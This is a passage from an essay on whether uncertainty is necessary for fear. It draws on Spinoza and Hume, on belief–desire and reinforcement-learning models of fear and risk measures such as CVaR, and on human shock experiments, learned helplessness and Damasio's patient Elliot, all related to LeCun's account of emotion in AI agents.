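These replies are reasonable, but making them means accepting the appraisal theorists' main point. Rolls's account requires judging whether the animal can respond, and Emanuel and Eldar's account of anger requires judging who acted. Both judgements are appraisals. A reinforcement learning agent can represent such things, but it needs more than a critic to do so. In LeCun's design, the evaluator and critic would only rate a thief and a landslide as bad. The world model would have to represent other agents and what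 they caused, and the configurator would have to respond differently to the thief and the landslide.

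## Fear as an uncertain bad outcome: definitions and models

LeCun's 2019 remark focused on how certain the bad outcome is, one of the judgements that appraisal theorists list. Not every definition of fear includes this judgement. *Fear of the Past* (Bordini and Torrengo, 2022) begins with Aristotle's definition, a pain or disturbance at the mental picture of some future evil, which doesn't mention doubt. Spinoza and Hume both made doubt essential to fear, and psychologists and computer scientists have since written formulas for similar ideas. The formulas differ widely in how fear changes as a harm becomes certain.

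### Spinoza and Hume

Spinoza's seventeenth-century *Ethics* (Project Gutenberg translation) defines fear as an "inconstant pain" that comes from the idea of something whose outcome we partly doubt. Without the doubt, fear becomes despair. Spinoza concludes that all fear contains some hope, because anyone who doubts that a harm will happen must also imagine something that would prevent it, and that thought is pleasant.

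This doubt is a state of mind and needn't match the facts. Spinoza notes that feeling no doubt is not the same as being certain, so a person could despair over a disaster that never comes. The event can also be in the past, as long as the person doesn't know how it turned out.

Hume tried to explain why doubt matters in the section *Of the direct passions* of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He thought that when an event is only probable, the imagination switches quickly between picturing the event and picturing its absence, and each picture brings a moment of grief or joy. The feelings fade more slowly than the pictures change, like the notes of a string instrument, so they mix. The mixture is fear if grief predominates and hope if joy does.

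Hume also described how the mixture changes with the odds. When the chances are equal, the passions are "rather the strongest", because the mind has the least to rest on. As the bad outcome becomes more probable, fear prevails "still more and more" until it turns into pure grief. These statements are hard to combine. Perhaps total agitation is greatest at even odds, while grief's share of it grows with the probability of the bad outcome, but then it is unclear at what odds a person is most afraid.

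### Fearing what is certain

Hume knew of cases that don't fit the view of fear as a response to an uncertain bad outcome. A prisoner sentenced to the rack, with no means of escape, trembles at the thought of it. A father hears from someone he trusts completely that one of his sons has been killed, but not which one. People tremble at the edge of a precipice even when they know they are safe and could go over only by choice.

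Hume replied that the prisoner's mind keeps recoiling from a thought that keeps coming back, which produces a passion much like fear, and that the father's imagination moves from one son to another. This may be good psychology, but it changes the theory by letting fear come from any unsettled state of mind, however likely the bad outcome is. A defender of the theory could then attribute such a state to anyone who seems afraid.

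A better reply is that the prisoner is certain he will be put on the rack but may not know when the guards will come, how long the torture will last or whether he will survive it. A test of whether people fear a harm they are certain will happen has to ensure that they are also certain of its timing and severity.

Other examples suggest that fear grows as a bad outcome becomes more certain. A cyclist who sees a car coming straight at them is terrified because a collision is so likely, while a slight chance of an accident on the way to work causes mild anxiety at most. But the cyclist may still have a moment to swerve, so we can't tell from this example what happens to fear when escape is impossible.

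Bordini and Torrengo discuss fear of things that may already have happened. For example, a plane passenger suddenly thinks that they left a burner on at home, or someone fears that their mother was on a plane that they know has crashed. In both cases the facts are settled, but the person doesn't know them. Hume's account covers these cases because he held that ignorance and real chance both cause fear.

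Bordini and Torrengo describe fear as an appraisal of something as dangerous, based on an awareness of future harm. A growling dog is frightening because it might bite. They usually describe the harm as possible or likely, but they also allow that the awareness may be that the danger *will* cause harm, in which case fear doesn't require doubt.

### Two ways of being afraid

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "afraid". People can be afraid that it will rain without being in a state of fear. Wayne Davis (1988), in *A Causal Theory of Experiential Fear*, calls the attitude towards rain "propositional" fear and the state of fright, terror or dread "experiential" fear. He argues that people experience fear when a propositional fear of harm that is on their mind at the time directly causes involuntary arousal and unhappiness. The more arousal it causes, the more afraid they are.

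The philosopher Robert Gordon classes fear and hope as "epistemic" emotions, which a person can have about something only while unsure of it. He classes anger and pride as "factive", because a person can be angry or proud that something happened only if it did happen and they know it. The uncertainty condition is convincing for fear that something is the case. It would be strange to say "I'm afraid that I failed the exam" to express doubt after reading the result.

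The claim that fear needs doubt is less convincing for experiential fear, since the prisoner seems to be in exactly the state that Davis describes. If Davis's definition is right and propositional fear needs doubt, the prisoner must be trembling because of something he is still unsure of, such as how long the torture will last.

Gordon also distinguishes between acting out of fear and merely being motivated by it. Davis gives the example of a driver who brakes in a leisurely way because they are afraid that they might collide at their present speed. The driver has a reason to slow down but isn't acting out of fear. LeCun's robot, which avoids the wet tiles because of a number in a sum, is at most like this driver, since it has nothing that corresponds to arousal.

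### Belief and desire

Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion*, makes the doubt condition exact. Let b be how strongly a person believes that an event will happen, from 0 to 1, and let d be how much they want it, with negative numbers for events they want to avoid. The person is afraid when

0 < b < 1 and d < 0

and the fear gets stronger as the size of d × b increases. If b reaches 1, they are unhappy instead of afraid.

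For an event with d = −10, the size of the product is 1 when b is 0.1, 5 when b is 0.5 and 9.9 when b is 0.99. Fear therefore grows as the person becomes more certain that the event will happen. Once the person is completely certain, unhappiness replaces the fear and should have the full strength of 10. In this theory, uncertainty determines which bad emotion a person has and makes it milder.

Reisenzein also proposes that innate comparators check each new belief against a person's existing beliefs and desires. When they find a match or a conflict, they produce a signal that draws attention to the new belief and helps update the existing beliefs and desires. If the signal is strong enough, it also causes a feeling, which makes the information available throughout the mind. This signal does some of the reorganising that Goldenberg and Gross require of an emotion.

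### An agent that looks ahead

Reisenzein's theory doesn't explain how an agent learns the probability of a bad outcome. In *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016) built a simulated agent that learns this. They dropped an earlier idea from Broekens's group, that fear is a low state value V(s), because V(s) averages over possible futures and they see fear as being about one particular bad future.

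Their agent uses a learned world model to simulate what could happen from its present state, s₀. For each state s′ that it might reach, it works out the probability of getting there and the prediction error it would then have. Fear is the worst product of the two:

F(s₀) = the lowest value, over all s′, of P(s′) × [R + γᵈV(s′) − V(s₀)]

P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′, R is the discounted reward collected on the way, and d is now the number of steps. If several routes lead to the same state, the agent adds up their contributions. Hope is the highest product instead of the lowest. Because the agent can identify which s′ produced the signal, it can also report what it is afraid of.

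In one test, the agent drove a taxi around a grid, picking up a passenger and dropping them off at a fixed place. A successful drop-off earned 1 point, but 30% of attempts failed, with a penalty of 0.1. The agent first completed the task after about 400 steps. It then showed no hope on its way to the destination, because no drop-off had failed yet and so its world model predicted success with certainty. After a drop-off failed at around step 500, hope rose each time the taxi approached its destination.

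The agent's estimate of the odds had changed, but the real odds had not, so the taxi example illustrates Spinoza's point that the doubt is in the mind. It also shows that an agent can be too inexperienced to have hope or fear about something that really is uncertain.

In the test for fear, the agent had to walk to a goal near a cliff. It lost 1 point for falling off and 0.001 for each ordinary step, and gained 0.02 for reaching the goal. On the squares beside the cliff, it had a 1% chance of slipping in each direction. Its fear signal rose as it approached the edge. An agent that simulated 100 futures, each four steps long, detected the cliff from up to four squares away. With only 15 futures, or with futures of only two steps, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four squares away and so produced no fear signal.

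The signal also depended on how the agent chose its actions. One version occasionally acted at random, and its fear rose steeply right beside the cliff because a random move might take it over the edge. Another version chose better actions more often and was very unlikely to step off. It showed more fear further away, where it was still likely to wander onto the slippery squares. The first version resembles the people in Hume's example, who are safe at a precipice unless they choose to take another step.

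Moerland and colleagues report that in early versions of the formula, an agent some distance from the cliff feared a step backwards more than a fall. The step was only slightly bad, but it was probable enough that the product of its badness and probability was worse. They corrected this by increasing the penalty for falling relative to the penalty for a step. They say even the final ratio of 1,000 to 1 is debatable. Because the measure depends so much on the choice of numbers, we can't yet use it to determine how afraid an agent should be.

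The fear signals did not affect these agents' behavior, so an agent without them would have walked the same route. The experiments show that a learning agent can compute something like fear, but not that it benefits from doing so.

### The simplest case

The effect of uncertainty is easier to see with a single event. Suppose that an agent will lose L with probability p and otherwise lose nothing. Its expected value is

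V = −pL

If the loss happens, the prediction error will be

−L − (−pL) = −(1 − p)L

Multiplying this by the probability p gives fear of size

p(1 − p)L

With L = 10, fear is 0.9 when p is 0.1, rises to 2.5 when p is 0.5, returns to 0.9 when p is 0.9, and is 0 when p is 1. An agent sure of losing 10 already expects that loss, so it anticipates no bad surprise.

This strongly supports LeCun's remark. The factor p(1 − p) is a standard measure of irreducible uncertainty, which remains even after the agent has learned the odds. The formula also separates a certain loss of 5 from an even chance of losing 10. Both have the same expected value, but the fear is 0 for the certain loss and 2.5 for the gamble.

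The derivation assumes that there is only one possible harm, that the agent knows its size and probability but cannot change them, and that V has already adjusted to the bad news. It also assumes no discounting, which matters less because discounting would reduce all the results by the same proportion.

If the agent's value estimate V has not yet been updated, it may still be 0 when the agent has just learned that it will certainly lose 10. The agent then anticipates an error of −10 with probability 1, so its fear is 10, and this falls to 0 only as V catches up. This could reasonably describe a prisoner who is terrified by the verdict and resigned a month later. But Moerland and colleagues designed their agent to spread each new observation quickly to all the values it affects, so that such delays would not distort the signal.

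The formula makes hope and fear equal at all odds. Escape has probability 1 − p and would bring a positive error of pL, so hope is also p(1 − p)L. This may fit Spinoza's view that the two always occur together, but a patient with a 90% chance of dying is surely more afraid than hopeful. Hume's mixture, in which grief takes over as the odds get worse, is more realistic.

Threat conditioning is also a problem for the formula. A rat that has always been shocked at the end of a tone should be practically certain of the shock when it hears the tone. The formula therefore predicts no fear, yet the rat freezes. A defender could say that the rat is unsure exactly when the shock will come, or could agree with LeDoux that freezing isn't fear.

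The drop to zero at certainty comes from a change Moerland and colleagues made to belief–desire theory. They replaced the desire d, which stays at −10 whatever the odds, with a prediction error, which shrinks as the agent comes to expect the harm. They had a technical reason: adding the same amount to every reward would change d but not the error. But the choice of baseline also determines whether certain harm is frightening in the model.

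### The worst few per cent

Another approach ignores average outcomes and looks at the worst ones. Hyvärinen, in *Threat as anticipation of possible frustration*, a chapter of *Painful intelligence*, compares three offers:

- 5 pieces of chocolate for certain
- an even chance of 10 pieces or none
- a 50% chance of 11 pieces, a 49% chance of none and a 1% chance of having to pay 50

Each is worth 5 pieces on average, but only the last contains a threat. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is a poor measure of threat because an unusually large prize would also raise it. Hyvärinen defines a threat as a prediction that, with high enough probability, the agent will incur a large enough reward loss over its whole future.

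Hyvärinen adds that a threat requires uncertainty, because it must be possible to avoid the harm. If the harm is completely certain, people feel something more like resignation. This combines two conditions, that the harm is uncertain and that it can be avoided. A patient waiting for a test result faces an uncertain harm that they can no longer avoid, and most people would call that frightening. Hyvärinen also gives the example of a very intelligent thermostat that reads a forecast of a night too cold for its heating system. He says it suffers from the threat, although it can apparently do nothing about the cold.

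Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, fits this approach best. It is the average of the worst outcomes, where a number α between 0 and 1 sets the proportion of outcomes that count. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, use CVaR to model how people and animals plan around dangers such as accidents and predators.

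When there are only a few possible outcomes, the boundary of the worst α can fall in the middle of one of them. For such cases Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, give the formula

CVaR_α[Z] = the highest value, over all ν, of ν − (1/α) × E[max(ν − Z, 0)]

Z is the uncertain outcome, E means the average, and ν (nu) is a trial cut-off. For a loss of L with probability p, only two cut-offs can give the highest value. Setting ν = −L gives −L, and setting ν = 0 gives −pL/α. Taking the higher of these,

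CVaR_α = −L × min(1, p/α)

With α = 0.2, the agent looks at the worst 20% of cases. If the loss has a probability of 10%, it happens in half of those cases and their average is −5. If the probability is anywhere from 20% to 100%, the loss happens in all of them and the average is −10.

That is CVaR without a baseline. Hyvärinen's formal definition subtracts the expected value first and then applies a measure of downside risk, for which he suggests CVaR as one option. Subtracting −pL from the result leaves a threat of size L × [min(1, p/α) − p]. The table compares the four measures for L = 10:

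| Chance of harm | Desire × belief (Reisenzein) | Worst anticipated error (Moerland and colleagues) | Average of worst 20% | Worst 20%, compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.6 | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | no fear | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both measures that compare the harm with what the agent expects fall to zero when the harm is certain. The last column peaks at α (here 20%) rather than at even odds. This fits people who are terrified of flying but calmly tolerate more likely troubles, and Hume's observation that a man in the slightest danger of torture will tremble at the thought.

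Some evidence suggests that people's choices depend on the worst outcomes. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed data from 792 people who made two linked choices on each of 200 trials, for rewards whose probabilities kept drifting. Adding CVaR to the model of their choices improved the fit slightly on average. The fit improved for only 40.2% of participants, but many of those were strongly averse to risk, with α below 0.2. Some people who seemed to be repeating old choices out of habit may have been avoiding options they knew less about. However, the worst outcome in the task was getting no reward, so the result is evidence about caution more than about fear.

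CVaR may also explain excessive worry. Suppose a journey has five stages, each with a 5% chance of death. An agent with α = 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of cases at a stage. Death occurs in half of those, so the agent treats a 5% risk as 50%. Gagne and Dayan show that this distortion multiplies if the agent applies the same pessimism again at every stage. The true chance of surviving the journey is 77%, but the agent values the journey as if it were 3%. In another of their examples, such an agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5.

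Gagne and Dayan suggest that anxious people might take fewer extreme precautions if they judged the journey as a whole instead of stage by stage. This is a plausible account of worry, and it doesn't require the worrier to misjudge the odds. But it depends on how people divide the future into stages, which nobody can observe directly.

### What would count as a test

"Uncertainty creates fear" could mean that an uncertain harm is more frightening than a certain harm with the same average. For example, an even chance of losing 20 would be worse than a certain loss of 10. The anticipated-error model and both versions of CVaR with α = 0.2 give this ranking. But this is just risk aversion, which Keramati and Gutkin's thirsty animal shows without representing uncertainty.

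LeCun's remark about giving up depends on a stronger claim, that a harm of the *same size* becomes less frightening once it is certain. A researcher could test this by telling people exactly what the harm is and when it will come, then varying only its probability, including 100%. The anticipated-error model predicts equal fear at 10% and 90%, and none at 100%. Plain CVaR with α = 0.2 predicts the same fear at every probability above 20%.

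The researcher could not rely on asking people whether they are afraid. If Reisenzein and Gordon are right about the word "fear", people who are sure of the harm will call their state something else, however bad it is. The researcher would need a measure that doesn't depend on the word, such as sweating, readiness to startle or narrowed attention.

The harm must also be equally unavoidable at every probability. Outside the laboratory, a person who is certain of a disaster usually can't prevent it, so certainty and lack of control occur together. If fear still fell at a probability of 100% when nobody could prevent the harm at any probability, that would support LeCun's view. If it didn't, people who give up when disaster is certain are probably responding to their lack of control.

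## Experiments on certain and uncertain harm

Psychologists have already run parts of this test, usually with electric shocks because they can control a shock's strength, timing and probability. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), one of the most detailed studies, tracked people's stress while the odds of a shock kept changing.

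### Snakes under rocks

Forty-five people played 320 rounds of a computer game. In each round they saw one of two rocks and had about a second to predict whether there was a snake under it. Every snake came with a painful shock to the left hand, at a strength the researchers had set for each person. A correct prediction earned five pence but did not prevent the shock, as the instructions explained.

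The two rocks' chances of hiding a snake added up to 100%, so if one hid a snake 90% of the time, the other did so 10% of the time. Every 26 to 38 rounds, the odds changed without warning to 90/10, 70/30 or 50/50, and when they were uneven, either rock could be the riskier one. On average, players predicted correctly in 68% of rounds.

To estimate what each player believed at each moment, de Berker and colleagues fitted a learning model to the player's predictions. In this model, the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, the learning rate depends on how unsure the learner is. The model keeps track of three kinds of uncertainty:

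- irreducible uncertainty, about whether this rock hides a snake, given the odds. It equals p(1 − p), so it is greatest at 50%.
- estimation uncertainty, about what the odds are.
- volatility uncertainty, about how quickly the odds are changing.

After several surprises, the model's estimate of the odds becomes less certain, and the next result changes that estimate more. The model predicted the players' choices better than two simpler models, one of which had a fixed learning rate.

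Players rated their stress 65 times during the game. The researchers tried to predict each rating from the previous one, the number of shocks since then, and either recent surprise or one of the three uncertainties. Irreducible uncertainty predicted stress best, and a player's own estimate of it was a better predictor than the true figure. Pupil size, measured in 22 people, and sweating, measured by skin conductance in 37, also rose with irreducible uncertainty. Both rose further after a surprising result.

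Players whose stress followed uncertainty more closely also made better predictions. De Berker and colleagues suggest that stress may help people learn about threats. But players who understood the odds better would probably show a closer link between stress and uncertainty even if stress didn't help them learn.

Because the odds were mirrored, a 90/10 split gave both rocks a p(1 − p) of 0.09, although one was dangerous and the other nearly safe. The study therefore shows that people were more stressed in unpredictable periods than in predictable ones, but not that a player facing a 90% chance of a shock was calmer than one facing a 50% chance.

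If both rocks appeared equally often, fear proportional to the probability of a shock would have the same average in every period, so the result counts against that simple view. But it doesn't distinguish the p(1 − p) curve from a tail-risk measure. For a shock of size 10, the average of the worst 20% of outcomes is 5 for the rock with a 10% chance of a shock and 10 for the rock with a 90% chance. The average across the two rocks is 7.5, compared with 10 when both have a 50% chance.

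The players were also trying to win money by predicting well, which is harder at 50/50, and some of their stress may have come from that. Pupils also widen with irreducible uncertainty in games about rewards, so wider pupils aren't a specific sign of fear. Since the probability of a shock never went above 90%, the study can't show what happens when harm is certain.

*Dread of uncertain pain* (Huang, Shang and colleagues, 2017) did include a certain shock. One cue always came before a shock, a second did so half the time, and a third never did. People reported more anxiety about the 50% cue than about the certain one, although it was followed by half as many shocks. The cue alone set the odds of a shock, so a difference in how much control people had can't explain this result.

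This result is the best support for LeCun's remark, since people reported less anxiety about an unavoidable shock when it was certain. However, they gave their ratings after the shocks, when they knew how each trial had ended. A lower rating for the certain shock also doesn't mean they had stopped being afraid of it.

### Knowing when the shock will come

Many more experiments have varied whether people know *when* a shock will come. The standard procedure is the NPU-threat test, which Christian Grillon and his colleagues developed. NPU stands for no shock, predictable shock and unpredictable shock. *Major Depression Is Not Associated with Blunting of Aversive Responses* describes a version in which each condition lasts 150 seconds and a coloured shape appears four times, for eight seconds each time. In the predictable condition a shock can come only while the shape is on the screen, whereas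 in the unpredictable condition it can come at any time.

The researchers measure how hard people blink at a sudden loud noise, because the startle reflex gets stronger under threat. This measure doesn't depend on what people mean by "afraid". According to *Don't worry, it won't be fine*, startle usually increases under threat of both predictable and unpredictable shocks, but more when the shock is unpredictable.

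A "predictable" shock here may still be uncertain, because the shape signals only that a shock is possible. In *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation*, Carsten, Härpfer and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version in which people saw a countdown from five and the shock arrived at "1". Of the 158 people they tested, 116 had a phobia, social anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Anxiety ratings and startle were highest for unpredictable shocks, lower for predictable ones and lowest when no shock could come.

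But a brain response called the P3, which reflects how much attention people pay to the noise, shrank by about the same amount under both kinds of threat. Carsten and colleagues interpret a smaller P3 as a sign that attention has moved to the threat, which would mean that the predictable shock held people's attention about as well as the unpredictable one.

The comparison also has a built-in bias because the overall average for the predictable condition includes the gaps between countdowns, when people know they are safe. Fear could be just as strong during the countdown and still have a lower average.

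Hur, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Anxiety and the Neurobiology of Temporally Uncertain Threat Anticipation*, compared only the periods of waiting. They scanned the brains of 99 people as they watched numbers on a screen. In the certain condition, the numbers counted down from 30 for 18.75 seconds and always ended with a shock, an unpleasant photograph and a matching sound, such as a scream. In the uncertain condition, the numbers were random and the wait lasted from 8.75 to 30 seconds, averaging 18.75 seconds. In both conditions, people knew that the shock was coming.

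People reported more "fear/anxiety" and sweated more when they didn't know when a shock would come. But a countdown to a shock at a known time still frightened them, and they reported far more "fear/anxiety" during it than during a similar countdown to something harmless.

Didier, Grogans and colleagues (2025), in *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, found the same pattern in 295 people. In standardised terms, the difference in ratings between threat and safety was about two and a half times as large as the difference between uncertain and certain timing. For skin conductance, the two differences were almost equal, so uncertainty had a larger effect relative to threat on the body's response than on people's ratings. This is only a partial replication because the participants came from two earlier studies, one of which included Hur's participants.

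Even a countdown contains some safety. When it reaches 20, people know that nothing will happen for several seconds. If they don't know the timing, the danger at each moment builds up instead. Suppose a shock is equally likely to come in any one of ten seconds. The chance that it comes in the first second is 10%. If nothing has happened by the start of the ninth, the chance that it comes in that second is 50%, and by the tenth it is certain. Statisticians call this the hazard rate:

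hazard rate = 1 / (number of seconds left)

Holley, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance*, varied the hazard rate and found that people felt more fear and anxiety as it rose, and gave up rewards to avoid the threat. This helps explain why unknown timing is so unpleasant. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that certainty removes fear, because the hazard rate in this example is highest in the last second, when the person can be sure that the shock is about to come.

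### Fear or anxiety?

Researchers who use the NPU-threat test often call the response to unpredictable shocks "anxiety" and the response to predictable ones "fear". Cornwell, Didier and colleagues (2025) report in *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* that many theorists and clinicians similarly define fear as a brief response to certain, close danger and anxiety as a longer response to uncertain or distant danger. Hur and colleagues accordingly describe their study as being about anxiety, although their participants rated "fear/anxiety" on a single scale.

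LeCun's 2019 remark is backwards in this vocabulary, where uncertainty produces anxiety and certainty is typical of fear. It would be unfair to reject the remark for that reason alone, because LeCun was speaking informally and "fear" covers both states in everyday English. But these experiments are evidence that uncertainty creates *fear* only if anxiety counts as fear.

The distinction between fear and anxiety would matter more if the two had separate machinery in the brain. Didier and colleagues found that the central nucleus of the amygdala and a nearby structure, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, both responded to threats whether their timing was certain or uncertain. An influential theory assigns fear to the first region and anxiety to the second, but neither distinguished clearly between the two kinds of threat, and the evidence was about 14 to 1 in favour of no difference between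 the regions. Parts of the frontal cortex did respond more when the timing was uncertain.

Cornwell and colleagues tracked this activity from moment to moment in 220 people, including the 99 in Hur's study. Activity stayed high throughout the wait when people didn't know when the shock would come, and rose in a burst just before the shock when they did. A pattern of brain activity that other researchers had validated as a marker of distress changed in the same way. The same circuit therefore seems to produce both responses, at different times.

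### Choosing to get it over with

The strongest evidence that people fear harm that is certain comes from their choices. In *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), Gregory Berns and his colleagues found that many people preferred to get an unavoidable shock over with sooner, whereas an agent that discounts later punishments should put it off. Some even chose a stronger shock immediately over waiting for a weaker one. During the wait, activity in parts of the brain that process pain rose faster in those who chose the stronger shock than in those who minded waiting less.

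Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) measured how this dread depends on the length of the wait in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*. People chose between, for example, nine extra shocks in five rounds' time and a different number later, with delays of up to about 15 minutes, and received the shocks they had chosen. Of the 33 people whose data the researchers used, 26 showed dread. Eight of them always took the earlier shocks, however many there were. Overall, people accepted the larger number of shocks in about a third of their choices.

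In the model that fitted best, dread grows as the pain gets closer, and a person deciding in advance adds up all the dread they expect to feel. In a simplified version, for a pain of size x that is T steps away, the total is

γᵀx + w(γx + γ²x + … + γᵀx)

The first term is the discounted pain. The terms in brackets are the dread at each step of the wait, and w is how much weight the person gives it. With a pain of 10, γ = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the totals are:

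| Steps until the pain | Discounted pain | Dread while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 18.4 | 24.3 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 44.8 | 44.8 |

Someone with these numbers would accept a pain of 20 now to avoid a pain of 10 in five steps. The total levels off with longer delays, as it did in the participants' choices. Story and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 30 other people about imaginary dental appointments up to eight months away.

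Dread at any moment may simply be the discounted expectation of pain. A critic computes the same quantity, so this result supports the main part of LeCun's account, though it contradicts his remark about certainty. His 2022 planner might even show dread, because it double-counts future harms and so would prefer to get a certain harm over with.

But choosing earlier pain doesn't prove that a person is afraid. *Social discounting of pain* notes that some researchers use "dread" for a felt or bodily state and others only for the choice of sooner pain. A person might also choose the earlier shock so they can stop thinking about it and concentrate on something else. Berns and his colleagues concluded that dread comes partly from attention to the expected sensation, not simply from fear or anxiety.

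Story and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier experiments. When people were told how long they would wait for a shock, their heart rate and skin conductance rose more and more steeply as it approached. These responses, together with the burst of brain activity that Cornwell and colleagues recorded, suggest that dread is more than a preference about timing.

### Is there always some uncertainty left?

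A defender of LeCun's remark could reply, as with Hume's prisoner, that these harms were sure to come but still uncertain in some respects. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: whether something will happen, when it will happen and how intense it will be.

In their own experiment, forty-eight people stood over a trapdoor that might drop them 75 centimetres at any moment, and also held a hand in ice water while two researchers watched and took notes. The trapdoor caused more stress than the ice water, but the experiment can't show that uncertainty was the reason, because the two tasks differ in many other ways. People might find even a scheduled fall more frightening than a cold hand.

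The reply is partly convincing against Story and colleagues' experiment, because they told people the average number of shocks to expect and the actual number varied randomly around it. Moerland and colleagues' formula would allow for some fear in that case. For example, if a shock is certain to come but its strength is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the worst anticipated error is −2, with a probability of one half. That gives a fear of 1, compared with 2.5 for an even chance of a shock of 10 or no shock.

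Uncertain timing can't explain the fear in Hur's experiment, because the countdown showed people when the shock would come. They also received it many times, at a strength they had helped to set. A little uncertainty remained, because they couldn't know which photograph or sound would come with the shock. But if uncertainty caused the fear, removing nearly all of it should have removed most of the fear, and people still reported far more fear than when they were safe. The burst of activity just before the shock is even harder to explain by uncertainty, because by then people had almost no doubt about the timing.

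If the defender insists that even a tiny doubt is enough, no experiment could count against the claim, because people can always doubt something about a future event, such as how well they will cope. The claim would also lose its connection with giving up, because the people LeCun had in mind are sure that something bad will happen but are often unsure of the details.

### Giving up

The classic experiments on giving up varied whether animals could control a harm, not how certain the harm was. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier put dogs in a harness and gave them shocks at irregular intervals without warning. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each of these dogs had a partner that received the same shocks but could not end them. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that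 had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to jump. Most of their partners did not, and many stayed where they were until the shock ended.

Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. The paired dogs had received the same shocks and were equally unsure when the next one would come, so certainty can't explain why only one group gave up. The experiment doesn't fully separate control from certainty, because a dog that can end a shock can also better predict when it will end. De Berker and colleagues note that rats show weaker stress responses if they can either predict or control the timing of shocks. Still, most of the dogs without control gave up even though they couldn't be certain when a shock would start.

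Maier and Seligman's *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) revises their original theory that animals learn that nothing they do makes a difference. Later experiments, mostly on rats, convinced them that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged harm and that animals learn that they have control. Long, inescapable shocks strongly activate serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, part of the brainstem, and these neurons suppress attempts to escape. If the animal can end the shocks, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the neurons. When researchers blocked that part of the cortex, rats that could end the shocks behaved afterwards like rats that could not.

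The same serotonin neurons also act on the amygdala, where they increase fear and anxiety. Rats that have been through inescapable shocks are more fearful afterwards, even though they do less to escape. This contradicts LeCun's remark, in which he treats giving up and no longer being afraid as one change. An observer might mistake a rat's stillness for a loss of fear.

Lack of control explains the giving up, but uncertainty can increase distress even when it leaves no room for control. The players in de Berker's game couldn't prevent a shock, whatever the odds, yet their stress still changed with the uncertainty. People in Hur's experiment also had no control in either condition.

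### What uncertainty adds

Uncertainty is probably not necessary for functional fear. People who know that a shock is coming, and when, still sweat more, report fear and attend to the threat. Someone who thinks uncertainty is necessary could follow Reisenzein and Gordon and refuse to call this response fear, but that would only change its name.

The evidence that uncertainty *raises* fear is much better. Not knowing when a shock will come makes the wait worse on average, by several measures, although some of the difference may arise because known timing also shows when it is safe. The evidence on not knowing *whether* a shock will come is weaker, because de Berker and colleagues tested no probability above 90% and Huang and colleagues collected ratings only afterwards. All these harms were also mild and brief, so someone facing a certain disaster might still become resigned over weeks or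 months in the way LeCun described.

Uncertainty can also characterize one kind of fear, the prolonged kind that many psychologists call anxiety. This distinction is useful, but it supports a weaker claim than the one LeCun made in 2019, because it doesn't explain fear of a certain and immediate harm.

LeCun's 2022 account, which dropped the condition about uncertainty, therefore fits these experiments better. A critic that predicts only the average cost could produce the response to a certain shock. The agent would also need to estimate the spread of possible outcomes, or how the danger builds up over time, to respond more strongly to an uncertain shock.

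## People who lack fear or emotional signals

Experiments with shocks can show what makes people afraid, but not whether they would be worse off without fear. To find out, researchers have studied people whose brain damage took away some of their emotional responses. The neurologist Antonio Damasio built a theory of decision-making around one of them, a man he called E.V.R. in a 1985 case report with Paul Eslinger and Elliot in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*.

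### Elliot

Elliot was a successful accountant, and *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as happily married, with two children and a leading role in his community. When he was 35, changes in his personality led doctors to find a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes, according to Loring and Meador's *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (2006). Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to the underside and lower inner surface of both lobes, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind and above the eyes.

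He went back to work after three months and soon quit to join a building partnership with a former colleague whom the company had fired. He lost all his savings. Other employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. On some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He refused to throw out dead houseplants, six broken fans, five broken television sets and three bags of empty juice cans. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes a description of him taking hours to decide where to eat, because he went through each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

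Yet two years after the operation, Elliot's verbal IQ was 120 and his non-verbal score was 108, where the average is 100. His memory score was 140. He did very well on a card-sorting test that doctors use to detect damage to the frontal lobes. He gave sensible answers about other people's problems. When an examiner described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient because the patient had once resorted to cannibalism to survive, Elliot said that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat people, not to judge them. The conclusion of one assessment was that his troubles were psychological and that psychotherapy could help.

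Elliot's emotional responses were weaker than other people's, but he still had some, although people who retell his story often say he lost all emotion. In Loring and Meador's summary of the 1985 report, his manners and temper were still appropriate. The evidence about his emotions came mostly from later tests. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that he and similar patients had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings, and that their bodies reacted unusually to emotional material but not to neutral material.

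### Somatic markers

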